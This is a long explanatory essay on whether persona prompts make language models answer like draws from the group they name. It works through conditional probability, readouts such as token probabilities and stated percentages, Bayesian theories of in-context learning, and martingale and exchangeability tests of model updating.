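# Do persona prompts make a language model answer as a conditional distribution over people?

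## What would it mean for a persona prompt to condition a model?

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, for example as a Catholic man with a graduate degree. Social scientists use persona prompts to simulate surveys, and AI researchers use them to find out whose opinions a model can reproduce. Both often treat the prompt as a condition in the statistical sense, so that the model's answers should follow the distribution of answers within the group the prompt names. Whether they do depends on what "condition" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

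### Models, prompts and personas

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). This is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. A model might consider "home" more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat".

Developers build today's assistants in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum arguments continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the result a base model and point out that predicting a forum discussion well requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then adjusts the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make helpful and accurate responses more likely. This matters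 for personas because post-training rewards the model for producing what its developers prefer, rather than for matching what people wrote, as pre-training does.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers learned in training). In the standard example, the prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then gives "goodbye", and the model has to supply the French. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as among the most striking features of language models and says its mechanism remains largely unknown. One family of theories treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about an unobserved task or author.

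Persona prompting counts as in-context learning under a broad definition, even though a one-line persona contains no worked examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that any context that helps a model predict what follows elicits a kind of in-context learning. They include role prompts, and cite an experiment in which a prefix about a "masterful French translator" produced better translations than a simple prompt with examples. This definition doesn't specify what the model picks up from the persona.

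A sociodemographic prompt is a persona prompt made up of group attributes such as sex, race or education. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) wrote 395 of them, one for each combination of sex, race, education and religion that they used from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US citizens. Each prompt describes the model as a US citizen with voting rights who is responding to a survey in 2020. One continues, "You are male. You are Hispanic. Your highest education is a Graduate degree," and a final sentence gives the persona's religion as Roman Catholic. The survey's question about abortion law follows, with numbered options that range from a total ban to free choice, and "other" at the end.

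That format suits a post-trained model, which follows instructions. For base models, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) instead uses an interview transcript that gives the participant's demographics in an earlier turn, and the model continues it. Even among post-trained models, the wording of prompts varies a good deal. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) identified nine common types in the literature, some of which suggest a group only through a surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

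### A table of 100 respondents

Suppose that a pollster asks 100 people whether they agree with some proposal, and notes who has a university degree. The figures are invented.

| | Agree | Disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Non-graduates | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Everyone | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of group and answer. Pick one of the 100 at random, and the chance of getting a graduate who agrees is 24/100, or 0.24. The marginal distribution of the answers ignores education: P(agree) = 52/100 = 0.52. A conditional distribution looks at one row only:

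P(agree | graduate) = 24/30 = 0.80

P(agree | non-graduate) = 28/70 = 0.40

Dividing the joint probability of 0.24 by the graduates' share of 0.30 also gives 0.80. Weighting the two conditional figures by group size and adding them gives the marginal: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.52. This is the law of total probability, and it holds automatically in a real survey because every number in the table comes from the same 100 people.

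Argyle and colleagues rely on this algebra for what they call silicon sampling, which uses a model in place of survey respondents. They write P(V, B) = P(V | B) P(B), where V is a vote and B a person's demographic backstory. The mix of backstories on the internet differs from the mix in the electorate, so they take the backstories from a national survey and use the model only for P(V | B). They acknowledge that this correction works only if the model gets P(V | B) right.

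### Conditioning, coherence and fidelity

In the weakest sense, a persona prompt conditions a model if it changes the probabilities of what comes next. This is true by construction, because a language model is a function from preceding text to next-token probabilities. Any text conditions the model in this sense, including a recipe or a row of commas. Marks and colleagues use the word this way when they describe a model that a prompt has "conditioned (in the sense of probability distributions)" to continue a dialogue helpfully.

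*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) writes p(r | q, π) for the probability of response r given question q and persona π. This looks just like P(agree | graduate), the probability that a person agrees given that they have a degree. But the model's probability is conditioned on words about a degree appearing earlier in the text, so someone has to show that the two probabilities match.

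Coherence is a stronger claim. A model is coherent if its answers under different personas obey the rules of probability among themselves, as if they were all computed from one table. Testing this requires no human data. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies the law of total probability to models' probability judgments, because a predictor that violates the law gives answers that depend on how a question is broken down. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that puts the number of black men at 100, of other men at 102 and of all men at 300. Its answers are inconsistent whatever the true numbers are, because the first two add up to 202.

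Fidelity is the claim that the model's answers match those of the real group. Li and colleagues write that if 80% of a group hold one belief and 20% another, a model prompted with that group's profile should reproduce the 80/20 split over many simulations. Checking this requires survey data, usually weighted to correct for who responded, as in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). Argyle and colleagues use a broader notion, "algorithmic fidelity", which also covers the relationships between attitudes and backgrounds. Many researchers call fidelity "alignment". In *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, Simmons and Savinov (2024) rightly prefer "fidelity" because "alignment" already has several meanings.

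Coherence and fidelity can come apart. Take two imaginary models and the pollster's question, with the share who agree under each prompt:

| Prompt | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a graduate | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| As a non-graduate | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| As any adult | 52% | 51% | 90% |

Model A's answers are coherent. With 30 graduates and 70 non-graduates in every 100 adults, the average is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.51, which is its answer for any adult. Its answers describe a possible population, but not this one, because they reverse the order of the two groups. A researcher who checked only the bottom row would miss this error. Model B's answers for the two groups are correct to the percentage point, but no population fits all three of its answers, because no weighted average of 80 and 40 equals 90.

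A model with perfect fidelity to every group and to the whole population would also be coherent, because the real figures are coherent. But in practice researchers check only some groups. The "structural consistency" that Li and colleagues ask for combines fidelity and coherence by requiring accuracy at every level, from men and women down to narrow combinations of four attributes. They stress that accuracy for men as a whole does not guarantee accuracy for young men or old men.

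It is also hard to ask a model about everyone, as the bottom row requires. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the default response as the one a model gives without a persona, but that response need not match the average of a country's adults. Li and colleagues use the question without a persona as their top level. A mismatch there may mean that the model is incoherent, or only that a question about abortion, asked without a persona, does not specify Americans.

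### Getting a distribution out of a model

A survey yields percentages by counting the people who give each answer. With a model, researchers must choose a readout, which is a way to turn the model's output into a distribution over answers. Three readouts are common.

One method is to read the probabilities the model gives to "1", "2" or "3" as the next token. APIs often report these as logarithms, called "logprobs". A single query is enough, but a model may begin with a phrase such as "My answer is", in which case its first token isn't an answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) therefore also tests a variant that rules out every token except the options. Li and colleagues instead scored five complete sentences of the form "The answer would be 1" for Meta's Llama models and rescaled the scores to sum to one.

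Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses 200 calls per condition at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unaltered. If the answer is a single token, the answer frequencies estimate the token probabilities, with some sampling noise. The frequencies can differ from those probabilities if the model writes something before it answers.

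The last readout asks the model to state percentages: how would this group divide among the options? Researchers call the result a verbalized distribution.

Comparing any of these with a survey takes a measure of distance. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the smallest share of probability that one must move to turn one into the other. For Model A's graduates (30% agree, 70% disagree) against the real ones (80% and 20%):

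TV = ½ × (|0.80 − 0.30| + |0.20 − 0.70|)

TV = ½ × (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50

Half of the probability is on the wrong answer. The measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* uses it because it is symmetric and gives an upper bound on how much the two distributions can differ in the probability of any event.

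How closely a model appears to match a group can depend on the readout. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, steered five models towards various groups, with personas alone and with personas plus examples of the group's answers to similar questions. They averaged the distances over questions on US politics, world values and taste in books. GPT-4's average distance was 0.550 by token probabilities and 0.229 by stated percentages. A blind guess that spreads probability evenly over the options scores 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than the blind guess on the first readout and much better on the second.

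Part of that gap is overconfidence. When Meister and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's token probabilities to make them less extreme, the distance fell to 0.273, so the token probabilities carry more information about the groups than the raw figure suggested. They also had models write 30 draws in a row as a string of letters, and GPT-4 scored 0.278. This method is coarse, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

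*BehaviorBench* (2026) finds stated percentages more accurate overall than repeated sampling, but not in every case. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on data from behavioural experiments, ranked second-best by sampling and last by stated percentages. The readouts can also differ on which answer is most popular, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how much they differ on this for the same group and question. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), sampling single choices of travel destination produced degenerate distributions, while a single request for percentages covered 34 or 35 destinations.

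A model that writes "80% of graduates agree" is describing graduates, not answering as one. Accurate stated percentages are good evidence that the model contains information about the group, but rather poor evidence that a persona prompt makes its answers behave like draws from that group. A claim of coherence or fidelity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the readout.

### Plausible text and population frequencies

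Some researchers think it is wrong in principle to read token probabilities as population frequencies. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, calls this an "illusion of probabilism". Madden argues that a model told to be a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say, based on traces in its training data. Its output reflects "conditional plausibility under the model" rather than a draw from a population of farmers. Madden also argues that the weights are static and that the model has no explicit belief to update. This part of the argument is weak, because a printed table of conditional probabilities is also static, yet a reader can still condition on a fact by looking up the right row.

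*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) has the better argument. It considers a coin that lands heads more often than tails, and argues that the probability a model should give to the word "heads" depends on the model's task. If the task is to continue text as people write it, the probability should match how often people would write "heads" there, which may be high for reasons unrelated to the coin. If the task is to predict a toss correctly, the model should put all its probability on heads, because the likelier side is always the best guess. The model should give the coin's real probability of heads only if its task is to report the odds.

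The graduates' 80/20 split is the right output for a model that mimics draws from the group. A model meant to give the best single guess should answer "agree" every time, and a model that continues text should follow whatever graduates tend to write, which may differ from both. Wagner and Abend connect these tasks with training. Pre-training fits a distribution of text. Post-training with rewards scores single responses rather than whole distributions, so it favours the best guess, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model.

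Text is also a skewed record of the world. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Even when the prompt determines the odds, a model's probabilities don't reliably match them. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that word choice, word order and word frequency all shifted the probabilities of the best models of the time, even in simple settings.

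A survey simulation should reproduce what people believe, including their false beliefs. Wagner and Abend object that a model should not give a flat Earth a 10% probability merely because a tenth of the population believes in it. That objection is fair for questions of fact, but it does not apply to personas. As a remedy, Wagner and Abend recommend asking for explicit percentages, which they admit are often poorly calibrated. This may well improve the estimates, but the model would no longer be answering as a member of the group.

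The objection doesn't affect the claim that a persona prompt conditions the model, since that claim requires only a distribution over plausible continuations. It mainly concerns fidelity, which is whether the model's token probabilities match the survey's figures. They may match, but nothing in the way a model works ensures it, so the match needs to be checked against real answers for each group.

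Coherence is also not guaranteed, even for a perfect model of text. Such a model would satisfy the law of total probability over texts, but documents in which somebody writes "I am a graduate" and documents in which somebody writes "I have no degree" do not together make up the documents in which somebody writes "I am an adult". People also tend to mention their education when it is relevant to what they are about to say. The model's answers after those three openings could therefore violate the law of total probability over people.

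## Why might training on text make a persona prompt act as Bayesian conditioning?

There are good reasons to expect some connection between a persona prompt and the answers of the group it describes, though the prompt isn't guaranteed to reproduce those answers. What people write depends on who they are, so a model that predicts text well should use whatever it can infer about the author from the text so far. Researchers who explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference therefore treat a prompt as evidence about who is writing.

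### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so to continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else such an unusual author would believe rather than rely on what most people think. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models produce.

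Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions which that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent neural network (an older design than the transformers behind today's language models) to predict them without author labels.

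The articles the network generated fell into nearly the same proportions, with 31% fitting an A author, 33% a B author and 36% fitting only an author who believes everything. A linear classifier also recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

That may be about as good as any guesser could do. Suppose that A and B are equally large and don't overlap (Andreas requires only that they differ), and that each token is one proposition. An author who believes everything then looks like an A or a B author only if the first five propositions all come from the same set, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. These authors write a third of the articles, so the best guesser is wrong in 1/3 × 1/16 = 1/48 of cases and right in about 98%.

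The internal state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set its starting state to the average state for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time. He describes a similar result for real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

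Andreas doesn't claim that language models do this reliably. He quotes text from a GPT-3 model in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them as a child, a contradiction no author with coherent beliefs would write. He also denies that a model as a whole has one set of beliefs. Its training data come from people who disagree, so at most it can represent the beliefs of whichever author the context suggests.

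### A mixture of personas

If each document comes from one kind of author, a prediction can be written as an average over kinds of author:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and c is a latent persona, meaning an unobserved type of author. The sum runs over all the personas. Each one contributes its own distribution of answers, p(y | c), weighted by how probable it is given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

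p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

The prior p(c) is how probable persona c is before the prompt, and the likelihood p(x | c) is how probable prompt x would be if that persona had written it.

Training on text pushes a model towards this formula if the text is produced in two stages, with an author drawn first and then the words. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For two-stage data, the predictor with the lowest average penalty is exactly the Bayesian average above, at every position in the text. Any mechanism that reaches this minimum must produce the same probabilities, so the result doesn't show how the model computes them.

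A small example shows how the prompt changes the weights. Suppose there are only two candidates, a cynic and everyone else, with prior odds of 1 to 9 for the cynic, and the prompt contains remarks that a cynic is three times as likely to make as anyone else. If the remarks are independent once the type of author is fixed, each one triples the odds. The last column gives the probability of a yes to a new question, to which 80% of cynics and 20% of other people say yes.

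| Remarks in the prompt | Odds for the cynic | Probability of the cynic | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

As remarks are added, the last column approaches 0.80 but never exceeds it, because a fifth of cynics say no. A model that works this way would preserve the disagreement within a group, as the conditional reading of persona prompts requires, even when the prompt leaves no doubt about which group is meant.

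Researchers can build such a mixture explicitly. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) specifies a fixed list of AI personas and a prior over them, takes the personas' answer distributions from a language model, and applies Bayes' rule to infer which persona a new user resembles. Nobody writes personas or a prior into an ordinary language model, so for such a model the formula is a hypothesis.

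The mixture hypothesis is also rather empty unless the personas are fairly few and resemble kinds of people. Any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture, for example by giving every document its own persona. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, as *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) summarizes it, post-training then selects and refines an Assistant from the personas learned in pre-training.

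### A proof for artificial text

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) were the first to develop this account for prompts with examples. They consider the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Their latent variable is a "concept", such as the way Wikipedia biographies give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, rather than a persona. A model that has learned to track such patterns within documents can use the examples to infer which pattern applies.

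Prompts don't look like the training documents. After giving Einstein's nationality, a biography continues with his occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Standard theorems about Bayesian learning assume that the data come from the process the learner models, so Xie and colleagues had to prove that the inference still works despite these jumps.

In their setting, each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process with an unseen state that changes at random from token to token and determines which tokens are likely. The concept fixes the probabilities of these changes. The model is assumed to fit the training distribution perfectly. Five further assumptions concern the text:

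- Dedicated hidden states produce the separator between examples, such as a line break.
- The separator is not much more likely under one concept than another.
- Each example in the prompt starts roughly as text does after a separator in training.
- The prompt's concept is one of those in the training distribution.
- Nothing in the prompt is impossible under that concept.

The proof tracks the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one. After n examples, this relative weight is the prior ratio times exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. For the cynic's remarks, r would be −ln 3, or about −1.1, so each remark cuts the relative weight of "everyone else" to a third of its previous value. If r stays below zero for every wrong concept, their relative weights all shrink towards zero. Xie and colleagues show that this happens under a "distinguishability"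 condition, which requires the examples to favour the right concept by more than the unnatural jumps can obscure. Longer examples help because a larger share of the prompt then looks like ordinary text.

Their main theorem states that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most likely answer becomes the correct most likely answer. It does not show that the model gives each answer the right probability. If a group splits 80/20 in favor of yes, the theorem's conclusion holds whether the model says yes 80%, 51% or 99% of the time. This is a serious limitation for survey simulation, which aims to estimate those percentages.

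Xie and colleagues also trained small models on GINC, an artificial dataset with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the length of the examples in the prompt and with their number, up to 64. With the longest examples and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy and a 16-layer one reached 85%. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept. It also failed when the data contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts, so varied training data alone was not enough.

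Two of the results are less encouraging for personas. The models failed on prompts built from concepts absent from training, which suggests that a model may not be able to condition on a kind of person who rarely appears in its training data. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although order should matter little if the examples are independent evidence about one concept.

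Later proofs give rates for finite numbers of examples, again under narrow conditions. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study models trained on several families of numerical prediction problems. They split the error into two parts, one due to the model's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and the other due to uncertainty about the task. Uncertainty about which family a problem belongs to vanishes exponentially fast as examples accumulate. But their transformer gives every example equal attention, and the bound on its distance from the ideal predictor grows when the inputs in a prompt differ from those in training.

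### Choosing examples by likelihood ratio

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, apply the formula to personas directly. They treat a language model as a mixture of persona distributions and ask which examples would do most to raise the weight of one persona. By Bayes' rule, these are the statements x with the highest value of

log p(x | persona) − log p(x)

A good example is therefore one that the persona is likely to produce but the model otherwise is not. Choi and Li estimate the first likelihood with a copy of the model fine-tuned on the persona's statements, and the second with the original model.

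They tested 99 personas from a collection that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. Each has 500 statements that fit the persona and 500 that oppose it, and the model has to say whether it would say them. Guessing scores 50%. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2:

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No persona | 65.5% |
| Persona named | 53.9% |
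| Persona described in one sentence | 74.9% |
| Three random examples | 79.7% |
| Three examples similar to the question | 84.6% |
| Three examples chosen by likelihood ratio | 88.1% |

When Choi and Li ranked statements by only one of the ratio's two terms, accuracy fell to about 72%, below random choice. Statements that are merely probable tend to be bland. For a persona interested in literature, the original model's top-ranked statements included "Books are an important part of my life", while ranking by the ratio selected longer and more specific remarks about fiction and imagination.

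However, the advantage of Choi and Li's method nearly disappears when all the methods choose only from statements that fit the persona. Random examples then scored 91.5%, similar ones 92.4% and their own method 93.1%. In the main test, the methods could also choose statements that opposed the persona. Most of the improvement thus comes from showing the model clear examples of the persona, which almost any theory of in-context learning would predict. The scores also depend only on whether "yes" or "no" is more probable, so they don't measure how accurate the probabilities are.

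### How fast a persona takes over

A Bayesian theory should predict how quickly examples change a model's answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five personas from the same Anthropic collection: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Post-training suppresses such answers, so the personas start with a low prior. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would, followed by a new question. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", averaged over 100 random sequences of examples for each setting.

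They also varied the model's internal state with activation steering. In this technique, a researcher records the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) for two contrasting sets of examples, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with the persona. Adding a multiple m of this direction to the activations while the model runs makes the persona's answers more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

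Bigelow and colleagues describe both effects with one equation, in which the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds for the persona against its absence:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b represents the prior, N is the number of examples, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and a·m is the effect of steering. Turning log-odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, so the answers change little at first, then quickly around even odds, and then level off.

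If every example carried the same weight, α would be zero and the evidence would grow in proportion to N, as it does for the cynic. Earlier experiments found that models gain less from each additional example, so Bigelow and colleagues let α be positive. If α is 0.5 and the cynic's other numbers stay the same, the evidence grows with the square root of N. Reaching even odds then takes 4 remarks instead of 2, and reaching a probability of 0.9 takes 16 instead of 4.

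Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, which is why Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change of prior. In the cynic's case with α at 0.5, steering that triples the prior odds would reduce the number of remarks needed for even odds from 4 to 1. Calling this a change of prior is partly a matter of convention, since a constant piece of extra evidence would have the same effect. The experiment can test whether the effects of steering and examples add in log-odds.

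The equation predicts the models' behavior to a good approximation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The equation also estimated how many examples would make the odds even, and those estimates correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, as did the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science.

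These impressive figures don't establish that the models perform Bayesian inference. The equation has four adjustable constants, and a high correlation is not hard to achieve when the curves all rise from near 0 to near 1. Leaving out steering strengths also tests interpolation within known personas rather than prediction for new ones. The equation fits averages better than individual prompts, and it fails under very strong steering, which drives the answers towards 50/50. Steering had no clear effect on one smaller model, Phi-4-mini. The discount for later examples also departs from the simplest Bayesian calculation. Martingale tests examine the rules of updating more directly, by checking whether a model's predictions drift as it generates its own further data.

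### From examples to a one-line persona

All of this evidence concerns prompts that contain examples, but a sociodemographic prompt usually contains none. In principle, Bayes' rule applies to a description too. A single sentence that is 81 times as likely to come from a cynic would shift the odds as much as four remarks that are each three times as likely to. But the likelihood of "You are a Catholic man with a graduate degree" depends on who writes that sentence in the training text. Catholic graduates rarely do, but novelists, survey designers and people writing instructions might. A model that inferred the author from the sentence could therefore infer any of them.

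For Llama 2, naming a persona was worse than giving no persona, and a one-sentence description was less effective than three random examples. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) also reports that narrative descriptions brought simulated personalities much closer to human data than imperative prompts did. Post-training may well teach a model to follow a persona instruction, but the model would then be following it because of that training rather than by inference about authors.

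Ordinary training text also fails to meet the conditions of the proofs. Web pages do not come from a handful of hidden Markov models, and many have several authors or no author with a consistent outlook. Baker and colleagues use a method that relies on the mixture formula, but they restrict it to small models trained on two-stage artificial data. They write that real-world transformers approximate the formula "at best loosely".

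The step from a persona to a population is larger still. Bigelow and colleagues compare one persona with its absence, and their datasets assign that persona a single correct answer to each question, so the model has no disagreement within the persona to reproduce. To answer as graduates do when 80% agree and 20% disagree, a model needs either a persona for graduates in general with that division built in, or many different graduate personas with the right weights, neither of which it needs to sort psychopaths from non-psychopaths.

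Even a perfect Bayesian predictor of text could get those weights wrong, because a graduate who posts about politics every day would count for far more than one who never writes.

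## Does in-context learning obey the rules of Bayesian updating?

Every Bayesian learner must follow certain rules whatever its prior, so researchers can test whether a language model follows them without knowing its prior. The tests mostly use coin flips and other artificial data. Models roughly follow the rules over short sequences and break them over longer ones, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

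### Order and self-generated data

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads, tails, heads. The order tells us nothing about the bias, so a sensible forecast of the fifth flip depends only on the count. Observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same probability:

p(z₁, z₂, z₃) = p(z₃, z₁, z₂)

The same must hold for every other reordering and for sequences of every length. Flips of one coin are exchangeable, but daily temperatures aren't, because each day resembles the day before.

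De Finetti's theorem, which Baker and colleagues apply to transformers, connects exchangeability to Bayesian inference. It states that any infinite exchangeable sequence of coin flips has the same probabilities as a mixture in which a coin's bias is drawn at random and the coin is then flipped independently. This mixture is the latent-persona formula with the coin's bias in place of the persona. A model whose predictions are exchangeable therefore behaves like a Bayesian learner even if nobody gave it a prior. Conversely, a Bayesian learner who treats the flips as independent given the bias must ignore their order.

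The second rule, the martingale property, concerns data that the learner generates itself:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

The left side is the model's prediction for the next observation, and the right side is its prediction for the observation k steps ahead, after it generates the observations in between. Flips that the model generates contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its prediction.

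A learner who starts out considering every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. After three heads and one tail, that is 4/6, or 2/3. If the learner now imagines a fifth flip, it comes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average doesn't move:

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

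If a model gave heads a probability of two-thirds, then moved to 0.80 after an imagined head and 0.60 after an imagined tail, its average prediction after one imagined flip would be 0.73. That is a rise of almost seven percentage points without any new evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call such shifts "introspective hallucinations".

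All exchangeable predictions have the martingale property, but so do some that aren't exchangeable. One example is a rule that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new coin flip (towards 1 for heads and 0 for tails). Its predictions don't drift on average, but it gives recent flips more weight than old ones, so order matters. A model that fails a martingale test therefore isn't making exchangeable Bayesian predictions, but one that passes might not be either.

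### Three experiments on artificial data

Falck and colleagues motivate the test with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and, to decide whether to stop the trial early, uses a language model to generate the other 50 one at a time. If the generated patients shift the model's predictions on average, the decision depends partly on how many patients the model generated. Madden applies the same point to a researcher who simulates a population by adding respondents to the prompt one at a time.

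Falck and colleagues used data with a known source, and their prompts stated what kind of source it was. In the first experiment, a coin landed on 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In the second, numbers came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third used short written patient records, in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one had a fictitious disease. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, and GPT-3.5. They ran GPT-4 on only some of the tasks because of its cost.

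For each coin and each normal distribution, the model continued the data 200 times. One statistic compares the average of the first half of the continuations with that of the second half, and the other checks how successive values are related. A violation is a result outside the range that a true Bayesian learner would produce in 95% of repetitions.

After 50 observed flips, most models passed the test over the next 25, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the test covered the next 100 flips instead of 25. When Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2 and Mistral 100 flips and had them generate 1,000 more, the violations became severe, with a continual drift towards 1.

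The normal distribution was harder. With a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on a short path. GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little. Their variance was 0.71, but a Bayesian learner given the true variance of 1 should produce numbers with a variance slightly above 1, because the mean is also uncertain. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

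Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as the prompt gets longer. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty about a coin's bias falls with the square root of the number of flips, so four times as many flips should halve it. Uncertainty fell more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

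GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only instruction-tuned models tested. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may have made them less Bayesian. That would matter for personas, since most persona prompts go to post-trained models, but results from two models are weak evidence.

Falck and colleagues conclude that their experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The experiments do falsify an exact version of the hypothesis, at least for these models. But a long path is a harsh test of an approximate version, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The models are also all several generations old.

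### Pricing the violations

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break the rules of Bayesian updating and argue that the useful question is how much worse this makes their predictions. They measure this in bits, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pre-training, so a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened receives a penalty of −log₂ p. The loss from not being Bayesian is the model's average penalty minus the Bayesian forecaster's.

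If the Bayesian forecast is 50% heads and the model's is 60%, the price is

½ log₂(0.5/0.6) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits per flip

Now suppose the model gives 60% when it reads the earlier flips in one order and 40% when it reads them in another. Each forecast has an expected excess loss of 0.029 bits, but their average, 50%, has none. Chlon and colleagues prove more generally that the expected excess loss for a randomly chosen order equals the excess loss of the forecast averaged over orders, plus a non-negative term for order sensitivity.

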